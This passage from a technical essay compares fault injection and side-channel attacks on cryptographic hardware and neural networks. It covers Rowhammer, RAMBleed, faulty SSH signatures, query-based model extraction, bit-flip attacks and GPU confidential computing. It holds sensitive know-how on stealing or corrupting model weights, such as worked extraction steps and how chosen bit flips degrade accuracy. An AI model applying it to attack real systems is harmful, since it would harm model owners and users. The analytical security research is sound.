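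Stolen secrets can lead to further harm. Someone with a signing key can forge signatures, and someone with a copy of a network can search it for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. BarraCUDA gives this search as one reason to steal parameters. But the attacker must still send the forgery or the altered input, and the device processes it exactly as its designers specified.

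A more serious objection is that attackers often use observation to prepare a fault attack. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that a GPU's magnetic field can reveal the sequence of a network's layers. An attacker can use such a trace to learn when each layer runs and time a glitch accordingly. Tajik and Ganji write that the last two layers are of particular interest for causing misclassification. They also note that a well-known method for finding a network's most vulnerable bits requires full access to its weights and gradients. If the developer keeps the weights secret, an attacker has to steal them first, for example through a side channel.

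Fault injection can also help an attacker make side-channel measurements. Kraken reports that the inputs to a language model's first layer could not be chosen freely, because the model converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers. It suggests that an attacker might have to use laser faults to hold some values constant while measuring others, but doubts that this is practical.

The objection is right about whole attacks, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a leak of the network's structure as harmless. But measurement and fault injection are still different steps. The network's answers stay correct until the attacker injects a fault, and the two steps call for different defences. A designer can hinder measurement by masking values with random numbers, shuffling the order of operations or adding metal shielding, but none of these detects a changed weight. A checksum over the stored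 weights can detect the change, but it doesn't hinder measurement.

### RAMBleed: a fault in the attacker's own memory

Attackers normally use Rowhammer to change someone else's data, but *RAMBleed* (Kwong, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) used it to read that data. Whether a memory cell flips depends partly on its neighbours. In one type of cell, a 1 tends to turn into 0 if the bits directly above and below are 0, but not if they are 1. Suppose the attacker stores a 1 in their own cell, directly between two copies of the same secret bit. If the attacker's bit flips under Rowhammer, the secret bit is 0. Otherwise, the secret bit is probably 1.

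Kwong and colleagues generally read secrets at three or four bits per second. They read a 2,048-bit RSA key from OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, at 0.3 bits per second with 82% accuracy. They then recovered the whole key using a known method for reconstructing RSA keys from incomplete information. DeepSteal later used a similar approach to steal the weights of neural networks.

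RAMBleed never changes the victim's data, and the victim's program computes correctly throughout. It is still a fault injection attack, because the attacker deliberately causes a physical fault and learns the secret from it. Classifying attacks by whether they change the computation therefore requires counting changes to any value on the device, including the attacker's own. RAMBleed also shows that although a disturbance can threaten integrity, a particular attack may breach only confidentiality.

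Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) makes the classification harder. ECC memory repairs a single flipped bit before any program sees it, so the attacker has no faulty value to read. However, the repair takes time, and Kwong and colleagues showed that an attacker can tell from the delay whether a bit flipped. The attack therefore combines fault injection with side-channel observation. Secret data can leak this way even when ECC corrects every flip and so preserves integrity.

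### Faults that nobody caused

An attacker can also exploit a fault without injecting one. Ryan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices*, studied faulty signatures that servers had produced by accident. When a user connects over SSH, the server proves its identity with a signature, often an RSA signature. Lenstra's formula can recover a secret prime from a faulty RSA signature, but only if the attacker knows the whole signed message.

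An eavesdropper on an SSH connection doesn't know all of it. The message x consists of standard padding, a, and a hash, h, a short fingerprint of the connection that depends on a secret shared by the user and the server. So x = a + h, and the eavesdropper knows only a. For a faulty signature S′, they can calculate

S′^e − a,

which exceeds a multiple of the prime q by h. The modulus N is an exact multiple of q. An ordinary greatest common divisor fails because of the extra h, but lattice methods, which search a regular grid of points for unusually short vectors, can still find q if h is small enough. The theoretical limit is about a quarter of the length of N. For a 2,048-bit key and a 256-bit hash, the calculation took 0.13 seconds.

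Ryan and colleagues applied it to seven years of internet scans. Of about 1.25 billion RSA signatures, 593,671 were invalid, and 4,962 of those revealed a private key. These signatures yielded 189 distinct keys, because many came from the same devices or shared a key. Nearly all of them came from one manufacturer's equipment. Most of the affected devices produced only faulty signatures in the scans, which suggests permanent hardware damage.

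The mathematics works for an eavesdropper, but despite the paper's title, all of these keys came from connections that the researchers' scanners, or those of the groups that supplied older data, had made to the servers. A separate tap on a university's wireless network recorded about 169,000 RSA signatures, none with the invalid padding that marks such a fault. At the scans' rate of about one revealing signature in 250,000, a sample that size would be expected to contain fewer than one.

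The attacker in this case changes nothing and reads an output that is faulty by chance. By the definition used here, this is only fault analysis, the second half of a fault attack. It is not fault injection, because nobody disturbs the server, nor side-channel analysis, because nobody measures the server's physical behaviour. A glitch sensor may therefore miss the fault, but a server that checks each signature before sending it is protected whatever caused the fault.

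### Faults that leave the output unchanged

In safe-error and ineffective fault attacks, the attacker disturbs the device but learns from outputs that are still correct. In those runs, the fault may have changed nothing. The definition of fault injection therefore has to include attempts to change the computation. Otherwise, the same pulse from the same equipment would count as fault injection in one run and not in the next.

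These attacks resemble side-channel analysis in that the attacker learns from how the device behaves, not from an error in its output. But the attacker has to disturb the device to get this information, because someone who only watched it would collect unbiased, correct outputs and learn nothing.

### "Active side-channel attacks"

Some authors call fault analysis an "active side-channel attack". They group it with passive observation because in both cases the attacker learns a secret through the physical device rather than through a weakness in the algorithm. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists hardware faults, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as hardware side channels. Potluri and Koushanfar's (2024) review of attacks that reverse-engineer networks lists side channels and fault injection separately. Kwong and colleagues describe RAMBleed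 as a "read side channel", although it depends on injected bit flips.

Using "side-channel attack" to include fault injection is harmless when the subject is stolen keys or weights, but it can mislead elsewhere. The 2025 survey defines side-channel attacks as a way to extract models, which excludes faults that only make a network err. It also says that hardware side channels require physical access, but Rowhammer does not. A buyer who reads that a chip resists side-channel attacks may assume that it also resists faults. Yet a defence against measurement can make faults more useful to an attacker, as when dummy multiplications in RSA made safe-error attacks possible.

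The word "active" is also confusing because it has a second meaning in network security, where an active attacker takes part in a connection and a passive one only listens. The scans that found the SSH keys were active in this sense, though they disturbed no hardware. A Rowhammer attacker does disturb hardware but may never exchange a message with the victim.

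## What has to be protected: a key compared with a neural network

Tajik and Ganji claim that protecting neural-network hardware differs from protecting cryptographic hardware in three ways. Cryptographic hardware usually has one asset to protect, the secret key, while a network has several. A cipher's design can be public, but a network's structure is itself worth stealing. An attacker needs the exact key to break a cipher but can copy a network with imprecise parameters. These claims are broadly right, but each has exceptions that matter to anyone planning or preventing a fault attack.

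### One asset or several

The first three columns of the table follow Tajik and Ganji's account of what an attacker can gain from a network. The last column adds the closest equivalent in cryptography.

| Asset | Gain from reading it | Gain from changing it | Closest equivalent in cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private records, or a dataset that cost a lot to collect | A network that learns the attacker's errors | The messages that a device encrypts |
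| Structure | Part of a working copy | A different computation | A secret cipher design |
| Parameters | The rest of the copy | Wrong answers until the device reloads them | The key |
| Correct outputs | Usually nothing, since the user sees them anyway | A wrong decision, or no service | A correct signature check |

Training data usually stays with the developer, but Tajik and Ganji point out that a smartphone stores the fingerprint or face data its owner enrolled. The phone compares each new scan with this data, so someone who obtains it may be able to unlock the phone. Their example for structure and parameters is a self-driving car, because a rival manufacturer can buy one and then has unlimited time to attack the chip inside. Someone who knows a network's structure and parameters can sometimes recover its training data too. The list of assets leaves out the user's inputs, which side-channel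 measurements can reveal.

Cryptographic hardware holds more than one secret too. Many signature schemes use a nonce, a number that the signer must use only once. In ECDSA, a common scheme, the signer picks a new secret nonce k for each signature and computes

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n,

where d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, n is a public number and r is a public value derived from k. Anyone who learns the nonce of a single signature can solve for the private key:

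d = (s·k − h) / r mod n.

The nonce is therefore a second secret, but attackers want it mainly because they can use it to recover the key. The same is true of the two primes in RSA. These cases support Tajik and Ganji's claim more than they weaken it.

Firmware, the program stored in a device, is a better counterexample. The manufacturer may want to keep it secret, and must keep it unaltered, because altered firmware could send out the key. Many devices therefore check a signature on the firmware when they start. A fault that makes the processor skip this check can give an attacker control of the device without any key. Tajik and Ganji mention a similar attack that uses a fault to get a chip past its authentication steps. If correct outputs count as an asset of a network, correct decisions should count as an asset of cryptographic hardware, so the claim about a single asset fits a cipher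 better than the product around it.

One device can also hold both kinds of asset. Most FPGAs load their configuration file from a separate memory chip each time they start, and on an FPGA that runs a neural network, this file includes the network. Tajik and Ganji note that the network's secrecy then depends on the file's encryption. An attacker who extracts the encryption key with a conventional fault attack gets the whole network without injecting a fault into any neuron.

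### Public designs and secret structures

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. As cryptographers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle, everything about a system except the key can be public. Designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design.

Not everyone follows this advice. The US government kept its Skipjack cipher secret for years, and the makers of Mifare Classic, a contactless card for buses and doors, kept their cipher secret too. Researchers reconstructed the Mifare cipher from the chip in 2008, and attacks on the card soon followed. In such products, the design is an asset mainly because secrecy hides its weaknesses. A network's structure can be valuable even if it has no weakness to hide, because someone spent time and money finding a structure that works.

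A developer could publish the structure and treat the parameters as the key, and many come close to doing so. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) considers products whose developers take a public image classifier and replace only its last layer with one trained on their own data. The structure and most of the parameters are then public, and only that layer is secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) notes that a few structures account for most deployed networks, although it also calls developing new ones extremely difficult. The value of a secret structure therefore varies by product. Tajik and Ganji's claim holds for a company with an unusual design, but not for one that uses a standard classifier.

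Even when a network's structure is public, its parameters make a poor key. A good key is random, so nobody can work it out from other information. Parameters come from training data, so a rival with similar data can train a network that does the same job without stealing anything. A network's answers also reveal something about its parameters, whereas a cipher's correct outputs reveal practically nothing about its key.

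Some developers also publish the parameters, as with the open-weight language model families Llama and Qwen. These parameters are not secret, but they must still be correct.

Cryptography also has data that can be public but must not change. A device that verifies RSA signatures stores the public modulus N. If an attacker can change N into a number they can factor, they can compute a matching secret exponent and sign whatever they like. An open-weight model's weights are likewise public but must not change, though the model is far larger than the modulus.

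### Exact keys and approximate parameters

If one bit of an AES key is wrong, about half the bits of the output will be wrong, so a nearly correct key is useless for decryption. A neural network's parameters don't need to be exact, because different parameters can produce exactly the same function, and nearly correct parameters can produce nearly the same function.

The neuron described earlier has weights 0.5 and −0.25 and bias 0.1. For inputs 1 and 2 its output is 0.1. Suppose that the next layer multiplies this output by an outgoing weight of 3, which gives 0.3. Now double the incoming weights and the bias, to 1, −0.5 and 0.2, and halve the outgoing weight to 1.5. The neuron's output doubles to 0.2, and the next layer again receives 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. This works for every input, because doubling a sum z never changes its sign, and so

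(v/2) · ReLU(2z) = v · ReLU(z)

for any outgoing weight v. Any other positive factor works as well as 2, so infinitely many sets of parameters compute the same function.

Neurons in a layer can also swap places without changing the network's output, if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10^89 ways. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) lists a further ambiguity for attackers who see only the predicted class. Adding the same amount to the scores of all classes, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the prediction unchanged. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that different parameters in multi-head attention, a standard component of language models, can produce exactly the same outputs. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot identify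 the original parameters.

Some ciphers have equivalent keys too. The Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), published in 1994, has a 128-bit key made of four 32-bit words. Each round adds two of these words to separate values derived from the data, then XORs the sums. Flipping the top bit of a key word flips only the top bit of its sum, because any carry out of that bit is discarded. Flipping the top bits of both words therefore has no effect, since the two changes cancel in the XOR. The other two words form a second such pair, so every key has three equivalents. RSA also has equivalent exponents. In the earlier example with N = 143, the exponent 43 produces the same signatures as 103. Attackers therefore need either the key or an exact equivalent, and a key that is merely close to one of these fails.

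For networks, there are degrees of success. Breier and colleagues use an existing classification with four levels:

- Exact extraction recovers the original structure and parameter values.
- Functionally equivalent extraction gives a copy with the same output for every input.
- Fidelity extraction gives a copy that agrees with the original as often as possible, including when the original is wrong.
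- Task accuracy extraction gives a copy that does the job at least as well, whether or not it makes the same mistakes.

How good a copy an attacker needs depends on what they want to do with it. Task accuracy is enough to sell a counterfeit, but fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original.

Imprecise parameters are enough to steal a model, but an attacker who later wants to flip bits in it may need the exact stored values. In the scaling example, doubling turns the weight 0.5 into 1. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 2^127, but the same flip in 1 gives infinity. An attacker who relies on a functionally perfect copy can therefore be wrong about the effect of a flip in the original. If the copy has its neurons in a different order, the attacker will also have the wrong position for the weight in memory.

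Tajik and Ganji's claim about keys is also slightly too strong. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers can consider a cipher broken if someone can distinguish its outputs from random data, even without learning any key bits. The Rowhammer attack on SLH-DSA forged signatures without recovering the main secret key. Even an approximate key can be a useful starting point. The RSA key that RAMBleed read contained errors, but an attacker can find and correct such errors using the exact relationships between the parts of an RSA key. Trained weights generally have no such relationships.

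### Extraction through queries

Carlini and colleagues argued that copying a neural network by querying it is like attacking a cipher with chosen messages. They added that it would be surprising if networks resisted such copying, since nobody designs them to.

Their method uses the bends in a ReLU network's output. As an input changes steadily, the output follows a straight line until some neuron's sum crosses zero, and there the slope changes. Take a network that consists only of the neuron above, with its outgoing weight of 3:

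y = 3 · ReLU(0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 0.1).

The attacker keeps x₂ at 2 and raises x₁. The output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 0.8, then rises with a slope of 1.5. The attacker then returns to this bend and varies x₂ instead. The output now rises as x₂ falls, half as steeply, so the second weight is −0.5 times the first. If the attacker sets the first weight to 1, the second is −0.5. The neuron's weighted sum plus its bias b must be zero at the bend, so 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 + b = 0, and b is 0.2. The outgoing weight must be 1.5 to match the slope. The attacker has recovered the doubled neuron from the scaling example, which gives the same output as the original on every query.

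In a larger network, the other neurons also add slopes. The attacker can still measure how much the slope changes at a bend, but needs a separate step, called sign recovery, to find out on which side the neuron is active. Once the attacker knows a whole layer, they can calculate its outputs, treat these as inputs to the next layer, and repeat the process.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003 (about 2^−25). They assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure, can submit any numbers as input and sees the full numerical output. The network also had to use ReLU and compute with 64-bit floating-point numbers, which are far more precise than the 8-bit or 16-bit formats common in practice.

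Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions. The original sign recovery took exponential time, which made it impractical for large layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reports that Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a faster method in 2024 and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that no earlier work had recovered neurons' weights, up to scale and sign, in networks of more than three layers, and proposes corrections for deeper ones.

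Attackers may not need to know the structure either, at least for small networks, so keeping it secret may not protect the parameters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the number of neurons in a layer, starting from one, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too high, the weights they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. They recovered the structure and parameters of every network they tested. The largest had about 55,000 parameters, and the faster of their two methods took 44 minutes and about 8.4 million queries. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did something similar for convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer sees only a small patch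 of the image, so the positions of the non-zero weights reveal the size and spacing of the patches.

Attacks are harder when the network returns only a label, such as "cat". *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop such an attack, and that finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reported extracting trained networks from labels alone. These networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but the inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly show how well the copies handle real images. Biswas and colleagues had less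 success with networks trained on small colour photographs. Their copies agreed with two such networks on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even though the extraction used internal values that a real attacker would not see.

Defences have not kept up. TraintoDefend (2025) trains neurons to have similar weights so that an attacker will confuse them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how the attack groups measurements by neuron. On six small protected networks, this raised the recovery of first-layer weights, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100%.

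For commercial language models, queries have so far revealed only a small part of the network. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each piece of text that could come next. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. Counting these ways showed that ada has 1,024 internal numbers and babbage has 2,048. The recovered layer was still ambiguous in the same way as the scaled neuron, though *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows the possible answers.

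Shi and Fu attacked parts further inside such models, but had to isolate them first. They took single feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a language model's parameters, from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They copied each block by choosing its inputs and reading its outputs directly. When the blocks computed with high precision, the copies had a median error below 1%. With the lower-precision arithmetic that deployed models use, the median error stayed below 5%, but no copy matched every stored weight. Nobody has yet shown how to work out a block's inputs and outputs from the text or scores that a complete model returns, so an attacker who wants all the parameters of a secret language model still needs another method, such as side-channel measurement or fault injection.

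### Size, replacement and storage

A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 GB, 500 million times as much. At four bits per second, a typical speed for RAMBleed, an attacker could read the key in about a minute but would need about a thousand years to read the model. The model's size helps an attacker who wants to change it rather than steal it, because they can choose from 128 billion bits and may need to change only a few.

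Replacing a key is usually quick. A computer can generate a new one in a fraction of a second, though distributing it takes longer, and a key burned into a chip can't be changed at all. Replacing a network's parameters requires a training run, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Retraining also does little to undo a theft, because the stolen network works as well as before whatever its owner does, whereas a stolen signing key loses most of its value once everyone stops accepting it. Repairing parameters that a fault has changed is much easier, because an operator who notices the change can reload them from a clean copy.

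Keys are also easier to store safely. A smartcard or security chip can hold a key and do all the calculations that need it, so the key never leaves the chip. Not every key has this protection; RAMBleed, for example, read an RSA key from ordinary memory. A large network cannot be kept in such a chip, because the processor needs billions of parameters for every answer and has to fetch them quickly. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a server usually copies the parameters into the GPU's own memory when the service starts and leaves them there unchanged while it runs. Common software also places them in large continuous blocks in a predictable order, so someone who obtains the raw memory contents can work out where each layer begins.

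### What confidential computing encrypts

Cloud customers can use confidential computing to hide a network from the operator that owns the hardware. The processor runs the customer's program in an isolated area that the operator's software cannot read, and lets the customer verify that this protection is on. The main processor encrypts this area's memory. On GPUs, the protection is less complete and depends on the GPU model.

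| Where the parameters are | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| On the link between the main processor and the GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| On the NVLink connections between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the GPU's memory | Not encrypted | Sources disagree |

The H100 column follows *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). It also states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its memory, but no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. A year later, Jain and colleagues state that both generations restrict access to the GPU's memory but leave the parameters there unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) confirms that both connections are encrypted. For the GPU's memory, it says only that the parameters are "protected", which could mean either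 encryption or restricted access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, says that a lack of transparency makes Nvidia's design hard to evaluate.

Many networks have none of this protection. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20%, and they say that most inference runs without it.

Access controls determine which programs may read or write a memory address, but Rowhammer changes a cell without writing to it. In unencrypted memory, the attacker can flip a single bit of a weight. If the memory is encrypted with AES, flipping one stored bit typically garbles a whole 16-byte block, or eight 16-bit weights, when the processor decrypts it. The attacker can no longer choose the new values, but the network still computes with wrong ones. Preventing the network from using corrupted weights requires an integrity check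 as well as encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes such a check for the main processor's memory, where Intel's hardware detects corrupted data, but the parameters are in the GPU's memory most of the time.

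## Accidental faults, chosen faults and the limits of fault tolerance

A wrong weight does not always lead to a wrong answer. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, whereas an attacker looks for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped. A network can therefore be very reliable under random faults and still be very insecure against an attacker who chooses the faults.

To put this more exactly, let L(i) be the accuracy that a network loses when bit i flips, out of n stored bits. Reliability depends on the average loss,

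(L(1) + L(2) + ... + L(n)) / n,

and security on the largest single L(i). Suppose a network stores a million bits, ten of which cost 90 percentage points of accuracy each while the rest cost nothing. The average loss is 0.0009 points, and even 100 random flips have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting one of the ten. An attacker who knows where they are needs one flip. If the attacker can flip several bits, the comparison is between an average set of that size and the worst one.

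### Graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if damage makes it perform somewhat worse instead of stopping it. Tajik and Ganji attribute the fault tolerance of neural networks to their distributed structure and redundancy. Many neurons contribute to each result, so an error in one of them has to outweigh the others before the answer changes.

Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, worked out how large that error must be. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 5.0 and "dog" a score of 3.2, and a fault raises one of the weights that feed the dog score by δ. If the neuron behind that weight has the output h, the dog score rises by δ × h, and the answer changes only if

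δ × h > 5.0 − 3.2.

With h = 0.5, the weight has to rise by more than 3.6. In the 8-bit format described earlier, with a scale factor of 0.01, one flip can raise a weight by at most 1.28. This adds 0.64 to the dog score, which is still lower than the cat score. Three such flips, in weights from three neurons that each output 0.5, add 1.92 and make the dog score higher. Random flips seldom combine this way, because they affect weights for different classes, raise some scores and lower others, and often change bits that have little effect.

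The belief that neural networks tolerate faults came largely from comparing them with the brain, which works well even though its cells are slow, noisy and unreliable. *Imperfect patterns* (Coyne, 2023) quotes the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland and the computer scientist Hinton, who wrote that their model's recall of stored patterns "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage". In the 2000s, fault tolerance was still a major reason for studying neural networks, according to *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019).

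*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) reviews earlier findings on fault tolerance in neural networks and calls them sometimes contradictory. One researcher had argued that neural computers would need especially good components because they have so many. Others found that pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a network, did not make it much less fault tolerant. That is odd if the tolerance comes from spare parts. Another group concluded that networks need suitable training to ensure fault tolerance.

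César Torres-Huitzil and Bernard Girau reviewed this field in 2017 and treated the natural fault tolerance of networks as real but limited, something designers could build on. Tajik and Ganji go further and say that tolerance is not intrinsic to networks but depends on their structure, size and training, and that a small network may have none.

Gleyo and Girau (2026) tested one such design choice in *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks*. They simulated spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses as biological ones do. Some networks produced their answer through a single output neuron, while others spread it over 50 neurons, each of which responded most strongly to a different range of values. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, disabling 10% of the neurons raised the typical error of the single-output network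 from 0.84 to 4.82, but that of the 50-neuron version only from 0.55 to 1.21. On house prices, spreading out the answer gave no advantage. The single-output network's error on the energy data was higher still, at 9.04, when the faulty neurons fired constantly instead of falling silent.

These figures are averages over many random choices of faulty neurons, so they measure reliability. Nobody in that experiment looked for the most harmful neurons to disable.

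### Ciphers have no such tolerance

A one-bit error in an early round of AES spreads over the whole block in the later rounds, and about 64 of the 128 ciphertext bits come out wrong. Cipher designers want this effect because if similar messages had similar ciphertexts, an eavesdropper could detect the similarity.

Nearly all early faults in a cipher ruin the output block, so the average one is about as bad for correctness as the worst. An engineer who needs correct ciphertexts therefore can't rely on fault tolerance and has to add a check. The location of a fault matters a great deal for the secrecy of the key, however, because differential fault analysis works with faults in the last few rounds.

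Alam and colleagues tried to make part of AES tolerate faults by computing it with neural networks. They trained networks to XOR a byte with a fixed key byte and look up the result in the S-box. They ran one network on a microcontroller, disturbed it with a laser, and measured a fault tolerance of 87%. For another network, with 128 neurons in its middle layer, they tried every possible wrong value of each parameter for every input. Of the 264,011,776 cases, 6,978 (about one in 38,000) gave a wrong output.

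That average is impressive, but for almost every weight in the second layer, some wrong value changed an output, so an attacker who can set a weight has many to choose from. Training the network with a penalty on large weights reduced the share of wrong outputs to about one in eight million, but not to zero. In cryptography, a tolerated fault may also be useful to an attacker. Ineffective fault attacks need a fault that changes the output for some secret values and not for others, and a partly tolerant network may behave this way.

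### Flipping one bit in 19 networks

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, tested how far graceful degradation extends to flipped bits. They took 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters and flipped one bit at a time. They measured damage by the relative accuracy drop,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

and called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits gave a drop of more than 0.1. For a network with 95.7% accuracy, that means falling below about 86%.

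Testing every bit of the largest network would have taken about 942 days, so the researchers tested every bit only in the small networks and a sample of bits in the others.

| Images | Networks | Bits tested | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 8 | Every bit of every parameter | 45% to 51%, but 99% in one network |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 6 | Exponent bits of every parameter | 41% to 47% |
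| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 5 | Top exponent bit of 20,000 random parameters | 41% to 49% |

Some flips did far more damage than the threshold requires. The paper's abstract says that most of the networks had at least one parameter where a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%, but its introduction says that all 19 did.

Nearly all the damage came from the exponent, especially its top bit. The next few exponent bits are already 1 in most trained weights, so flipping them makes the weight smaller. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted flips by direction, no flip from 1 to 0 caused a drop above the threshold. This fits the number format, in which shrinking a typical weight changes it by less than 1 and reversing its sign changes it by at most 2.

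ReLU explains why about half the parameters were not vulnerable. If the flip hits a positive weight, the neuron passes on an enormous number that overwhelms everything else. If it hits a negative weight, the neuron's sum usually becomes hugely negative and ReLU replaces it with zero. The network then loses one neuron, which it tolerates well. A comparison of two networks that differed only in their activation function supports this explanation. In the original, 50% of the parameters were vulnerable, while in the copy, whose activation function let negative values through, 99% were.

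Redundancy, by contrast, gave no protection. Doubling the width of every layer in one MNIST network roughly quadrupled the number of parameters, but the vulnerable share stayed at 50%, so an attacker had about four times as many targets. Dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques that tend to keep weights small, hardly helped either.

Hong and colleagues cite an earlier result that seems to show the opposite. A CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of them. But 2,600 flips spread evenly across the bits of 32-bit numbers would hit the top exponent bit about 81 times, and by the figures in the table, more than 30 of those hits would be damaging. The two results are compatible only if the earlier errors were milder than evenly spread flips in this format, so describing errors as random does not fully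 specify a fault model.

Random flips alone are a serious problem for floating-point networks. Hong and colleagues estimate that a single random flip in VGG16, their largest ImageNet network, has at least a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage. This is the 42% chance for flipping a top exponent bit, divided by 32 because a random flip may hit any of the number's 32 bits. If each flip has the same chance, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of 100 flips will cause serious damage.

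They also simulated an attacker who can cause Rowhammer flips but can't control where they land in the memory of the program that runs VGG16. They ran the simulation 25 times with flips recorded from each of 12 memory modules. The attack damaged the network in an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs, so an attacker doesn't always have to choose where the flips land to damage a floating-point network. The module most prone to flips gave 24 successes, and another gave only one. The program crashed in just six of the 300 runs, so an operator would rarely have had a crash as a warning.

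The damage a single bit flip can do depends on the number format. When Hong and colleagues stored one of their MNIST networks in 8 bits per parameter, no single flip lowered its accuracy by more than their threshold for damage. This result does not cover attackers who can flip more than one bit.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) shows a large gap between the average and worst case for faults in ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. The network's weights were stored at 8 bits each, about 93 million bits in total. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. When a search chose the bits, a median of 13 flips lowered accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, where guessing would score 0.1%. The network is robust to random faults, but testing only with random flips would miss its vulnerability to chosen ones.

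More random testing would not have closed the gap. There are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million. If a tester tries a million random sets and finds no serious damage, a standard rule of statistics lets them be 95% confident that fewer than three sets in a million are destructive. That is a strong result for reliability, but about 10^88 sets could still be destructive, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker searches for it using gradients, which show how each weight affects the error, instead of trying the sets one by one.

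The average can also hide damage because harmless bits outnumber harmful ones. Quantized networks keep a few parameters at high precision, such as the biases of image classifiers, commonly stored as 32-bit integers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* compares random flips in these parameters with random flips in the quantized ones. In six quantized classifiers, the 8-bit parameters made up 90.3% to 99.8% of all parameter bits, so most random flips landed there. Measured by the average squared change in the network's scores, however, a flip in a typical group of biases had 65 to 12,000 times the effect of a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. In a version of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the median loss from one random flip was 75 points in the high-precision parameters and 0 points in the quantized ones.

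This qualifies the lesson of the ResNet-18 control. Rakin and colleagues needed gradients to find the right bits among the quantized weights, but an attacker who knows which parameters have the wider format, and none of their values, can do much more harm than random flips would. Faults range from accidental ones, such as those caused by cosmic rays, to ones chosen with full knowledge of the network, with many degrees of choice in between. Anyone making a claim about worst-case damage therefore has to specify how many bits the attacker can flip and how precisely they can choose them.

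### Faults in working data centres

Computers in ordinary use also give wrong results. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware doesn't report the error. In 2021, Meta's engineers described a processor with a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. A program that used such calculations for file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out of its output.

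Google's engineers reported in the same year that they were finding a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. One of these cores made a consistent mistake in AES. It could decrypt whatever it had encrypted, so a test on that core would have passed, but decrypting the ciphertext on any other machine produced nonsense. Unlike errors caused by cosmic rays, the errors of such a core recur whenever it repeats the same operation, so tests with random bit flips don't represent all accidental faults.

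Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks on a single calculation, so faults are routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and only six to silent data corruption. Six is best read as a minimum, because corruption that doesn't stop the job is counted only if someone notices it.

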